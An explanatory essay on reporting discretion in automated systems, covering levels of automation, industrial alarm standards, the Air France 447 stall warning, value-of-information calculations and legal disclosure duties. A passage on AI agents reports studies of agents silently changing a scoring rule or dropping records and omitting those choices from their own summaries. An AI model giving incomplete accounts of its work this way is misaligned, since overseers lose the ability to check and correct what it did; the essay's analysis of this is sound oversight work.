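# How far automated systems should decide what their human operators are told

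## Supervising a machine through what it reports

People who run modern industrial plants rarely see the process they supervise. An operator at an oil refinery sits at a bank of screens in a control room, some way from the equipment. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. A control system uses these readings to open and close valves, keeping each value near its target, and to generate the display on the screens. The operator watches the screens and steps in when something looks wrong.

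Suppose a pump begins to overheat. The control system detects the rising temperature, starts the standby pump and stops the hot one, and the flow through the plant hardly changes. The system can then sound an alarm, add a line to an event log that the operator will see only if she opens it, score the event for importance and display it only if the score is high enough, or display nothing because the flow is back to normal. The plant is in the same condition in every case, but what the operator knows about it differs. After an alarm, she knows that she has no spare pump left, whereas if the screen stays blank, she may not find out until the second pump fails.

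How much of that choice should belong to the system is an old question in cockpits and control rooms, and AI agents have recently brought it into offices. An *operator* is a person who supervises an automated system and can intervene in what it does, such as the refinery technician, a pilot with the autopilot on, or a programmer who has handed a task to an AI agent. The *automated system* is whatever does the work under that supervision, from a simple control loop to a language model with access to a computer. A *report* is anything the system uses to bring a matter to the operator's notice, such as an alarm, a number on a display or a written summary. *Withholding* is any way a system keeps something it has registered from the operator's notice.

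*Reporting discretion* is a system's freedom to decide whether, when and how to tell the operator something. A formula or learned model inside the system makes each decision at the time, without a person looking at the particular case. The rule the system uses to decide is its *reporting policy*, which may be written by engineers or produced by training.

*Oversight* is the operator's work of finding out what the system is doing, judging it, and correcting it where necessary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, distinguishes four forms. Developers give instructions and set limits before they delegate a task, plan jointly with the agent, monitor it as it runs, and review the result afterwards. Monitoring and review depend directly on what the system shows. The earlier forms depend on it less directly, because people base their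 next instructions on what they learned from the last run. An approval button is therefore a poor sign that oversight exists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, their mental load, and whether the situation recovers.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to sort the relation between operator and machine into levels comes from a 1978 study by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied undersea teleoperators, vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Murky water hid the work from the operator, signals arrived late, and a computer could manage short stretches of the job alone. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents the levels as a response to the popular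 opinion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the list in 2000, and most people now quote their version. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints it but calls it "mind-limiting", a complaint with some merit. The levels are as follows, with the lower ones slightly shortened.

| Level | What the computer does |
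|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the human takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time for a veto, then executes |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked |
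| 9 | Informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human |

Levels 1 to 6 differ in who picks the action and who can stop it. From level 7 on, the computer always picks the action and carries it out, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it tells the human. In the hot pump example, the alarm corresponds to level 7, the log to level 8, the importance score to level 9 and the blank screen to level 10.

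At level 7, the system necessarily informs the operator after it acts, so she cannot prevent the action but can count on learning of it. How useful this is depends on whether she can still do anything about it. She can restart a pump, for example, but cannot recover gas that the system has already vented. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise argues that once an opaque AI agent has done something irreversible, asking the human about it is notification rather than control.

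Operators can also miss information that a system displays. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. During the approach, the pilot moved the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, changed to a mode called HOLD in which it does not control airspeed. The cockpit display showed the new mode, but neither the two pilots flying the approach nor the observer behind them noticed the change. Oversight failed here even though the system did not withhold the information, and the remedies for missed information differ from those for withheld information.

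At level 8, the operator has to ask for information, and she may not think to ask unless she suspects something. This is less of a problem if she asks routinely. A technician who reads the event log every hour has something close to level 7 with a delay.

Under level 7, a screen with no reports means that nothing happened, provided the reporting channel works. Under level 9, it may also mean that something happened and the computer rated it not worth reporting. The operator can resolve this ambiguity only by trusting the reporting policy or checking another source.

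Versions of the list differ on this step. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on the ground systems that control spacecraft, restate the 1978 levels. In that version, the computer decides *what* information the human should receive at level 9, and at level 10 it also decides whether she should receive any. Choosing what to report is different from choosing whether to report. A system could report every pump changeover faithfully and leave out that the standby pump is overdue for repair. Sheridan's 2014 list has nine levels and goes straight from informing the human "only if requested" to ignoring her. It omits the only step in the 2000 list that explicitly gives the computer discretion over reporting, and Sheridan doesn't explain why.

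### Freedom to act and freedom to withhold

A designer can let a system decide what to report without giving it full freedom to act, or the reverse. If the list is read as a series of steps, though, it suggests that a system gets discretion over its reports only after it has full freedom to act.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system shows how a machine can be given more freedom to act without changing what it reports. When another aircraft comes too close, the system announces a manoeuvre to the crew. Ordinarily the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it instead. This changes only who flies the manoeuvre. The system still announces it to the crew, who must still monitor it and can take over at any moment. Even so, some people outside the flight deck concluded that the pilot was now "no longer in the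 loop", as Save (2014) points out in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*.

The reverse is also possible. Software that monitors a plant without controlling any of it may still have a great deal of freedom to choose which readings reach the main screen. The ten levels barely account for such a system. Level 3 partly covers this freedom, since the computer narrows the alternatives to a few and the human choosing among them may never learn of the others.

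Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens saw the difficulty, and in the same paper of 2000 they split automation into four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can be highly automatic in one and hardly at all in another. Save worked on a European air-traffic project that developed a separate scale for each function. Above a manual baseline, the scales have five levels each for acquiring and analysing information, six for deciding and eight for acting. The project drew on 26 existing automated functions, including tools that predict conflicts between aircraft. Some of these tools run only when the controller requests it, while others raise an alert by themselves. Save places the tools that wait for a request lower, because the machine does less of the monitoring. Sheridan and Verplank's scale places "only if asked" above "necessarily informs", because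 there the machine has already acted and the human knows less about it. A single number for how automated a system is therefore can't show how much it tells its operator, since waiting to be asked lowers the number on one scale and raises it on the other.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* proposes treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, rather than as a single scale on which more of one always means less of the other, so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. Reporting is one area where more automation need not mean less control. A fully automatic pump changeover that always produces an alarm may leave the operator with more control than a semi-automatic one whose side effects are hidden.

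### Objections to the scale

Other critics would drop the levels altogether. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning first object to using them to predict operators' performance, workload and understanding of the situation. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments in support of such predictions, but only four had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning find little sign in those four, or in their own simulator experiment with licensed nuclear operators, that the level of automation predicts any of these outcomes in complex work.

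They add that real equipment does not fit a single sequence of levels. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and then revised them, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off in whatever combination suits the flight. At a 2014 workshop on drilling automation, a speaker asked whether anyone present had found the levels useful, and nobody had. Their last objection, the most relevant to reporting, is that people who are used to asking "which level?" stop asking other questions, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether exchanges with the machine should take place with a single crew member or in the open.

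*Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the original paper never set out to guide design. That is fair, but it hardly helps researchers who used the levels for prediction. The criticism matters less here, because it is still useful to ask whether a function reports always, on request, by its own judgement or never, even if the answers predict nothing and don't fall into a single order. The levels also remain in use for classifying systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied them to software that helps analysts explore data through charts. It found examples of five of the ten levels. The highest was a system that acts autonomously and informs the human, so there were no examples of the levels at which reporting becomes optional.

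### Agents that write their own account

Optional reports are harder to avoid with AI agents. Refinery engineers can list most of the states a pump can be in and decide, before the shift begins, which of them deserve an alarm. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes an ordinary process, which executes a program written beforehand, from an agent, which pursues a goal and works out its course of action as it goes. If nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, nobody can write a complete list of the events to report, so something has to choose what to report at run time. Foster describes oversight as changing from issuing commands to allocating attention.

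Agents also now take on long stretches of work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less and that leading models could already complete many of them. By the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models could complete nearly all of an expanded set, and METR needed longer tasks. These times are for human workers. An agent may work faster, leaving its user to review a working day's worth of decisions made in less than a day.

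In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe choices by agents that the user may never see. One agent, evaluating software, changes the scoring rule from requiring an exact match with the right answer to accepting a similar meaning. Another drops incomplete records before an analysis, which changes the population the result describes. Either choice may be reasonable, but it can alter what the conclusion means. The user's main source is often the agent's closing summary, which the agent writes afterwards, so the model that made a choice also determines whether the summary mentions it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents are detrimental to effective human oversight.

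### Three positions

There are three main answers to how much reporting discretion a system should have.

Under *wide discretion*, the system reports only what it judges the operator needs. One argument for this is that alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them. A good system would spare a refinery operator the reports of a hundred harmless changeovers and tell her about the one that used up her last spare pump. The approach therefore depends on how well the system distinguishes harmless events from important ones, especially in unusual situations, which its designers knew least about.

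*Strict reporting* is a rule that the system must report every event of a defined class, such as every changeover, however unimportant the system judges it. The argument for this rule is that part of the operator's job is to catch the system's mistakes, and a system that has misread a situation is likely to misjudge its importance too. A reporting policy that relies on the system's judgement would then fail at the same time as the system. However, somebody has to define the class beforehand, and a class wide enough to include unexpected events may produce more reports than the operator can use.

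*Bounded discretion* lets the system rank, group or delay items, but forbids it to erase any of them or to withhold those on a fixed list. The system may place the changeover below a pressure warning or group it with other equipment changes, but must include it somewhere. If "no spare pump left" is on the list, the system must report it to the operator, however unimportant it judges the item to be. This arrangement combines features of the other two and can fail in the same ways as either. An item ranked two-hundredth is effectively hidden, and a delayed report may reach the operator after the second pump has stopped. How well the arrangement works depends largely on who draws up the list and whether there is a time limit on delays.

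## Ways of withholding, and whose judgement each one uses

Even under strict reporting, a system withholds some information, because nobody wants an alarm for every brief fluctuation in a sensor reading. The effect on the operator depends on whether she can still find the information later and whether she has any reason to look for it.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) has separate terms for several ways of withholding an item. A Norwegian research institute wrote it for offshore oil and gas installations after the Directorate found the alarm systems there unsatisfactory. The first four terms below come from it, and the rest are ordinary words for other things a system can do with an item.

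| Form | What happens to the item | Can the operator still find it? | Does she know something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal validation | The system checks whether a reading is trustworthy, and may discard it | Only if some display shows the raw reading | Only if the system marks the signal as unreliable |
| Filtering | The system removes it before it reaches any display or list | No | No |
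| Suppression | The system keeps it off the main display but leaves it at a more detailed level | Yes | Yes, if the system marks what it has suppressed |
| Shelving | The operator moves it to a separate list for a time | Yes | She does, but the next shift may not |
| Delay | The system holds it back for a set time or until a condition changes | Later, if the problem lasts | Usually not during the wait |
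| Ranking | The system places it above or below other items | Yes, if she reads that far | Nothing is missing, but she may not know what she hasn't read |
| Summarising | The system replaces several items with one shorter one | Only if it keeps the originals | She knows that detail is missing, but not which |
| False reporting | The system shows something untrue | Not from that display | No |

Validation is about whether a reading is true, while most other forms of withholding are about whether it matters. If a wire breaks in a pump's temperature sensor, the sensor may read 900 degrees, and an alarm based on that reading would send the operator looking for a fire that doesn't exist. But discarding the reading leaves the pump with no temperature alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate therefore wants the operator warned about any unreliable signal that is directly relevant to her work.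 It also says an unreliable signal must not suppress an alarm. For example, a control system may normally hide the low-flow alarm while a pump is switched off, but if the signal showing whether the pump is on has failed, the alarm must appear.

Control engineers use "filtering" for two different things. Signal filtering, which the Directorate recommends, smooths a raw measurement so that small, rapid swings don't set off an alarm repeatedly. Alarm filtering removes an alarm from every part of the system after it has been generated. The Directorate advises against this because an alarm that is useless as a warning may still be useful information about the state of the plant. Signal filtering still requires a judgement about what counts as noise, and a filter that smooths too heavily will also hide a short, real spike.

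The Directorate's preferred alternative is suppression. Pumps are supposed to stop and pressures are supposed to fall during an emergency shutdown, so alarms for these events should be removed from the main display. An alarm for a valve that fails to close should stay there. Suppressed alarms remain on the detailed diagrams of the plant, where they are marked as suppressed and less conspicuous than the others. The Directorate also recommends showing the alarm that triggered a shutdown and suppressing those that follow from it.

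A delay can turn into filtering without anyone intending it. If the system waits ten seconds before it sounds a low-flow alarm and the flow recovers after eight, the alarm never sounds. The Directorate accepts such adjustable delays for switches that flicker, but otherwise wants an alarm on the main display within two seconds. Recording the eight-second dip in the event log would be enough to make the delay count as suppression rather than filtering.

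Ranking alarms doesn't remove any of them, and in the Norwegian scheme the machine also decides little. Engineers assign each alarm one of at most four priorities, which operators can't change, and aim for about 80 per cent of the alarms that occur to have the lowest priority. Ranking can also mean that a system calculates a new rank for every event, which leaves much more of the judgement to the machine.

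In alarm systems, an aggregated alarm is a kind of summary. A single alarm such as "compressor trip" stands for a group of smaller alarms, which remain one level down. If the operator can't open the originals, a summary filters out everything it omits.

False reporting isn't strictly withholding, but the two often occur together. A display might show "standby pump available" when the standby pump is already running in place of one that was running hot. This error can occur without any intent to deceive, for example if the display shows the last command sent rather than the pump's measured state. A false report is worse than a missing one because it gives the operator a reason not to check.

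### Who took the alarm away

The Norwegian definitions mostly sort alarms by where they end up. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international descendant, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), sort them by who removed them and why. Both use "suppression" for any way of keeping an active alarm from being announced, including shelving. An operator *shelves* an alarm for a limited time, logic that engineers built in beforehand *suppresses it by design*, and staff take it *out of service*, typically for maintenance. The IEC standard sets separate requirements for each category, including separate displays, and also has plants monitor for unauthorised suppression.

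Separate lists are useful because the operator needs different information about the alarms on each. If she finds a shelved alarm, she can ask the colleague who shelved it. If the alarm is on the suppressed-by-design list, she needs to know what the engineers assumed about the state of the plant. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls shelving a "last resort" against nuisance alarms, asks the operator to record her reason, and suggests a time limit so that nobody forgets an important alarm.

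Neither standard has an obvious category for an alarm that a learned model withheld because it rated the alarm unimportant. Such an alarm would presumably count as suppressed by design, although no designer chose to suppress that particular alarm.

### Weak and strong discretion

A system exercises reporting discretion when it has registered an item, the people in charge have left open what should happen to items of that kind, and the system's own processing of the case decides the outcome. A system applying a fixed rule also runs a calculation when the rule applies, but it has no discretion because its designers have already decided the outcome. Shelving doesn't involve discretion by the system either, because the operator makes the decision herself.

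Importance scores can reflect either the engineers' judgement or the system's. If the formula is short, engineers can work out which alarms it will keep off the screen and approve the list, which makes the score a fixed numerical rule. If a learned model combines hundreds of readings, nobody has approved its choices individually or even by class, and it makes sense to call them the system's own.

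How much freedom this gives the system depends on its instructions. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing about judges, distinguished three meanings of "discretion". A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense. He has to judge who they are, but the order sets a standard and he can get it wrong. An official has discretion in another weak sense if nobody can review or reverse his decision, as with an umpire's call. If the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has *strong* discretion, because the lieutenant has set no standard for choosing them. Other people can still criticise his choice as foolish, but they can't say he disobeyed the order by making it.

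An instruction to report every changeover that uses up the last spare pump leaves the system almost no discretion. "Report what the operator needs to know" leaves it a great deal, but only in the weak sense, because engineers can later examine an omission and conclude that the system misapplied the standard, provided they agree on what the operator needed. Few people would deliberately tell a system to report whatever it likes, so strong discretion is more likely to arise when somebody gives an AI agent a task and never mentions reports. Even then, the agent may have learned a standard in training, though perhaps one the operator has never seen.

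Filtering also makes the system's decision final in Dworkin's sense, even if nobody intended that, because the operator can't overrule the removal of an item she doesn't know exists. If the item is only suppressed, she can still find it and overrule the system. Filtering that uses a little machine judgement may therefore be riskier than suppression that uses a lot.

### Warnings held back at take-off

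During an airliner's take-off there comes a speed beyond which stopping on the runway is more dangerous than continuing. A chime for a minor fault just before that point could lead a pilot to brake hard at high speed for no good reason, so manufacturers program the aircraft to hold back many of the less urgent warnings. On Airbus airliners this lasts roughly from 80 knots until the aircraft is 1,500 feet up, and the display shows "T.O. INHIBIT" while it is in force. An engine fire still produces a warning. (On Norwegian oil platforms "inhibit" means something close to the reverse, which is blocking an automatic shutdown while still showing the operator the alarm.)

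In the terms above, this is a delay. The crew can see that the aircraft is set to hold back warnings, but not whether it is holding any. If the fault is still present at 1,500 feet, the message appears then.

The computer checks the phase of flight and holds back reports of the faults on a list that engineers drew up long before. It has no discretion, and any change to the list needs approval. If the list includes a fault the crew should have heard about at once, the manufacturer and the authority that certified the aircraft have to answer for it.

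### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air-accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from its recorders.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes the aircraft uses to measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed, and at 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep for the wing to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped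 just after the captain had come back. By then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The A330's warning computer sounds the stall alarm when the measured angle of attack exceeds a limit. It treated the angle as invalid if all three airspeed measurements were below 60 knots, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work and could otherwise set off false warnings. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and moving much faster than that. Even the last recorded values, 107 knots over the ground and a descent of 10,912 feet a minute, imply an airspeed of roughly 150 knots, ignoring wind.

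About half a minute after the warning stopped, the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the correct movement. The angle of attack decreased, the measurements became valid again, and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, which was the wrong movement but stopped the warning.

The 60-knot rule didn't cause the stall, and the crew had already let 54 seconds of continuous warning pass. The BEA thought the warning's stopping and starting may have made the situation considerably harder for the captain to analyse, but that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time he returned. The designers' worry about false warnings was also reasonable. When the investigators compared 17 similar events, they found that many crews noticed the stall warning and tended to regard it as inconsistent.

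Here too, the computer applied a fixed rule and exercised no discretion. It rejected the angle-of-attack measurement as invalid, which in effect filtered the alarm. The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack, so they couldn't look up the value the computer had discarded. Silence could mean that the wing was flying normally or that the computer had no usable measurement. The designers had assumed that a very low airspeed reading meant very little airflow, which was false in a deep stall. The Norwegian ban on letting an untrustworthy signal suppress an alarm doesn't strictly cover this case, because the rule invalidated the alarm's own measurement, but the reasoning behind the ban applies. The BEA recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

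The fault display on the same flight also left out the cause of the failures. Several systems had detected that the airspeeds were wrong, but the display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. This is the opposite of the Norwegian advice to show the first alarm and suppress those that follow from it. The display also ranked its messages by priority, which made them replace one another so quickly that the crew had more trouble understanding the situation. Engineers had decided all of this in advance as well. When a machine is given no discretion, people have to make the judgement years earlier, without seeing the case.

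Responsibility for such a rule lies with the people who wrote and certified it. The BEA does not apportion blame, but French courts have ruled on it for the crash as a whole. A lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The court's grounds, as reported in Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*, included the companies' failure to deal sooner with the risks of pitot icing and inadequate pilot training. Those grounds don't settle who would answer for the 60-knot rule on its own. Both companies have denied the charges, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over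 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) predicted that the legal battle would continue.

### A line missing from a summary

Suppose the refinery operator comes on shift and asks a language model to summarise the night's 200-line log. One line records that the standby pump is overdue for repair. The summary is clear and everything in it is true, but it doesn't mention the pump.

Whether the model exercised discretion depends on how the line about repairs was lost. If other software cut the line to fit the log within the model's input limit, the model never received it and so withheld nothing. If the line was in the input, the model exercised discretion, because its own processing left the line out and nobody had decided beforehand what should happen to such lines. The discretion is weak even if the operator typed only "summarise this", because a summary is supposed to keep the main points and she can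 compare it with the log. If she had asked for anything that limits which equipment she can run tonight, the omission would have been a plain error.

It is harder to say that the model *judged* the line unimportant. Engineers can look up an alarm's importance score, but a language model writes its summary piece by piece and may never have rated the line about the pump in a separate step. If the operator asks why the line is missing, the model generates a new explanation, which may not describe what happened. The definition of discretion therefore requires only that the system's processing determined whether the operator was told, and does not assume anything like a deliberate decision.

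As long as the operator can read the log, the model has in effect suppressed the line. If somebody deletes the log, or she never had access to it, the model has filtered the line. Either way, she knows that a summary leaves things out, but that gives her no particular reason to think of the pump.

Nobody can fine the model or take away its licence, so responsibility for the omission falls on the people around it. If the operator knew that the summary was partial and could easily have opened the log, some of the responsibility is hers. More of it falls on the company if it told her to work from summaries, and the supplier's share depends on what it promised the model could do. With the take-off rule, an investigator can find the list and the people who approved it. Here, somebody approved a system that would leave out some lines, without knowing which, and nobody approved leaving out the line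 about the pump.

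## What it means that an operator needs to know something

Engineers can fault a system for ignoring the instruction "report what the operator needs to know" only if they agree on what the operator needed. People use the phrase in at least three senses. On the *decision reading*, the operator needs information if it would change what she does next. On the *request reading*, she needs whatever she would ask for if she knew it existed. On the *oversight reading*, she needs whatever helps her keep judging the system itself, including how far to trust it and when to take over.

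The readings often give the same answer. If a line is probably leaking, the operator would act on the news and would certainly ask for it. The readings differ on less dramatic items. If the refinery breaks its production record overnight, she would like to know, but the news changes nothing she does and reveals little about the control system, so she needs it only on the request reading. But near the end of a double shift, she might prefer not to hear about a sticking valve that will keep her another two hours, although it ought to change what she does.

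The sharpest disagreement is over a fault that the system has already corrected. Suppose a flow sensor reads too low and the control system opens a valve too far, then checks a second sensor and closes the valve again, all within four seconds. The flow is back to normal and the operator has nothing to do, so on the decision reading she doesn't need to know. Some operators would ask about the fault, but not all. On the oversight reading, it may be the most useful event of the night to know about, because it shows that the system acted on a bad measurement.

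She can learn little from one such slip, but may learn a great deal from several. Suppose that slips occur at random, that a sound control system makes one a year on average and a failing one makes four a month, and that the operator begins the month thinking there is a 2% chance that hers is failing. If she learns of only one slip that month, the chance stays at about 2%, because a failing system would usually have made more. If she learns of three, it rises to about 98%. A system that assesses each slip separately may report none of them. She would learn little even from a report of the third if she had never heard about the first two.

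In principle, the decision reading can cover this, because whether to leave the system in automatic mode during next week's start-up is also a decision, and three slips should affect it. But to work out how much the slips matter to that decision, the system would have to estimate how likely it is to be failing. A reassuring estimate would be weak evidence for the operator, who is trying to judge the reliability of that same system for herself.

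The oversight reading also has a weakness, because almost everything a system does is some evidence of how well it works, and the operator doesn't need an alarm for all of it. A monthly count of corrected slips would have been enough in the example, but news of a leak can't wait until the end of the shift. Anyone who claims that the operator needs to know something should therefore also say how soon she needs to know it.

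### What a report is worth

The decision reading is the easiest to put into numbers. In the simplest case, decision analysts define the *value of information* as the expected gain from learning something before making a choice, a definition for which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer from 1959. For a report to an operator, the value *V* is the loss she can expect without the report minus the loss she can expect with it:

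$$V = \sum_s p(s)\,L(a_0, s) - \sum_s p(s)\,L(a_1, s)$$

Here *s* stands for each possible state of the plant and *p(s)* for its probability. *L(a, s)* is the loss if the operator does *a* while the plant is in state *s*. Without the report she does *a*₀, and with it she does *a*₁. If the report wouldn't change what she does, the two halves of the formula are equal and the report is worth nothing.

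Suppose there is a 5% chance that a line is leaking. An unhandled leak causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit the plant uses, and isolating the line causes a loss of 10. Without a report, the operator does nothing, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 10 for isolating the line as a precaution. With a report, she sends someone to check, which establishes whether the line is leaking, and she isolates it only if it is. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the report is worth 4.5. If the attention it takes is valued at 0.2, the system should make the report, for a net gain of 4.3.

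Now suppose the system misreads a fall in pressure as sensor drift and puts the probability of a leak at 0.1%. It expects a loss of 0.1 without a report and 0.01 with one, so it values the report at 0.09. It stays silent because that is less than the loss from taking up the operator's attention. The true probability is still 5%, so staying silent adds 4.3 to the average loss. The system's arithmetic is correct, but it misjudges what the operator needs to know because it underestimates the probability of a leak.

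| Probability of a leak, according to the system | Value it puts on a report | Value minus the cost of attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.3 | Report |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.7 | Report |
| 0.2% | 0.18 | −0.02 | Silence |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | −0.11 | Silence |

Small errors do no harm in this example. The system reports the leak as long as it puts the probability above about 0.22%, so it would have to underestimate the probability more than twentyfold to fail to report it. An error that large is more likely to come from a wrong explanation of the readings than from a slightly inaccurate number. Advocates of strict reporting have this kind of error in mind.

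If the chance of a leak really is 0.1% and the system reports it anyway, the operator loses 0.11 on average. She loses about 39 times as much from a mistaken silence, so with these numbers it is better to report too much than too little, at least until there are so many reports that she loses more than 0.2 from each one.

Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a version of this formula for NASA's Mission Control in Houston, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. If an engine developed a problem while firing, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry's method finds the best action given all the sensor data and the best action given only the data on the screen. It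 then uses the probabilities based on all the data to calculate the expected value of each action, and the difference is the value of showing the rest of the data. A fuller version also accounts for the harm caused by the delay while the engineer reads.

By this measure, a true reading can have negative value. An engineer who sees a very high temperature without the other readings that reveal a broken sensor might stop an engine that should keep firing. This is an argument for withholding the temperature, although showing the other readings with it would also solve the problem.

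Horvitz and Barry calculate the probabilities with a "gold-standard" model, and at first assume that the engineer's beliefs match it. To represent trainees, they asked expert trainers to remove distinctions from the model until it resembled what a trainee would believe. But they still judge the trainee's actions by the full model, and they leave the problem of an incomplete or inaccurate model to future work. In the meantime, engineers could open any data the system had, and a prototype used the formula only to highlight important readings in colour. In the terms used earlier, it ranked the data without filtering any out.

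The formula also leaves out anything the operator knows and the system doesn't. If a technician has just radioed the operator that he can smell gas near the line, learning of even a small fall in pressure is worth far more to her than the system calculates.

### What agents must tell their principals

Lawyers call a fact *material* if it matters enough to someone's decision that whoever holds the fact must tell them. Fields of law differ on how much the fact must matter and on whose view of its importance counts.

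In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control, as a stockbroker or an employee does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out this definition, summarizes American common law and influences judges but isn't a statute. Its section 8.11, which O'Hare (2019) quotes in full, requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know or should know if those facts are material to their duties or if they have reason to know the principal would want them. The principal can ask not to be told about something, and the agent may have to keep quiet because of a stronger duty to somebody else.

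The phrase "would wish to have" is close to the request reading. The duty also supports the oversight reading. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that it helps the principal exercise control and covers facts about what the agent has done or failed to do. An employee who sent a large payment to the wrong account and recovered it the same day would probably have to tell the employer, even though the employer has nothing left to decide about the payment.

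A Delaware court applied section 8.11 to a chief executive in *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016). A shareholder alleged that Marissa Mayer had asked a board committee to approve a large pay package while withholding the name, position and qualifications of the man who would receive it. The judge held that officers must give directors the information they need to do their work, and found that the shareholder had a proper purpose for inspecting Yahoo's records. O'Hare doubts that other Delaware judges will quickly follow this ruling. The state's supreme court had earlier based officers' duties on corporate law, under which an officer's silence breaches a duty only if it is disloyal.

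Even where a duty exists, whoever holds the information has much of the practical power. O'Hare describes the "board book", typically 200 to 300 pages, that directors receive before each meeting. The chief executive has the final say over its contents. Directors can demand more, but they are often poor at asking. In a 2016 survey of directors, 31% said more concise reporting would improve the flow of information, and 36% said more frequent updates would.

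### What shareholders and patients must hear

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered what a company must tell shareholders before a vote. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and put five nominees on its ten-member board. The board approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a statement recommending it. A shareholder sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. That fact affected whether shareholders could trust the board's recommendation, so they had a use for it on the oversight reading.

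An appeal court had treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact doesn't have to change her vote, as long as it would have mattered significantly in her deliberations. This test is broader than the formula for the leak, which gives no value to a report that leaves the decision unchanged.

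The Court also considered what the shareholders already knew. The statement had disclosed National's 34% holding and its five nominees, so the justices did not think the importance of the missing fact about the chairman was obvious enough to decide without a trial. If the statement had omitted the holding and the nominees too, they would have called it misleading. They wanted courts to resolve doubts in the shareholders' favour, partly because managers control what the statement contains.

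Companies would like a numerical test because it is easier to apply. But Rose (2017) recounts in *The “Reasonable Investor” of Federal Securities Law* that the US securities regulator rejected one in 1999, and that the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected other clear-cut tests for fear of giving fraudsters a roadmap. A manager who knows the exact threshold can keep a bad fact just below it.

Doctors used to have more freedom to decide what to tell patients. In *Sidaway*, a 1985 British case, Lord Diplock argued that the medical profession's own standards should determine which risks a doctor mentions. He wrote that mentioning a risk, if it had any effect on a patient, could only deter her from treatment that the expert thought was in her interest. He objected to telling her because it might change her decision, but on the decision reading that is the best reason to tell her.

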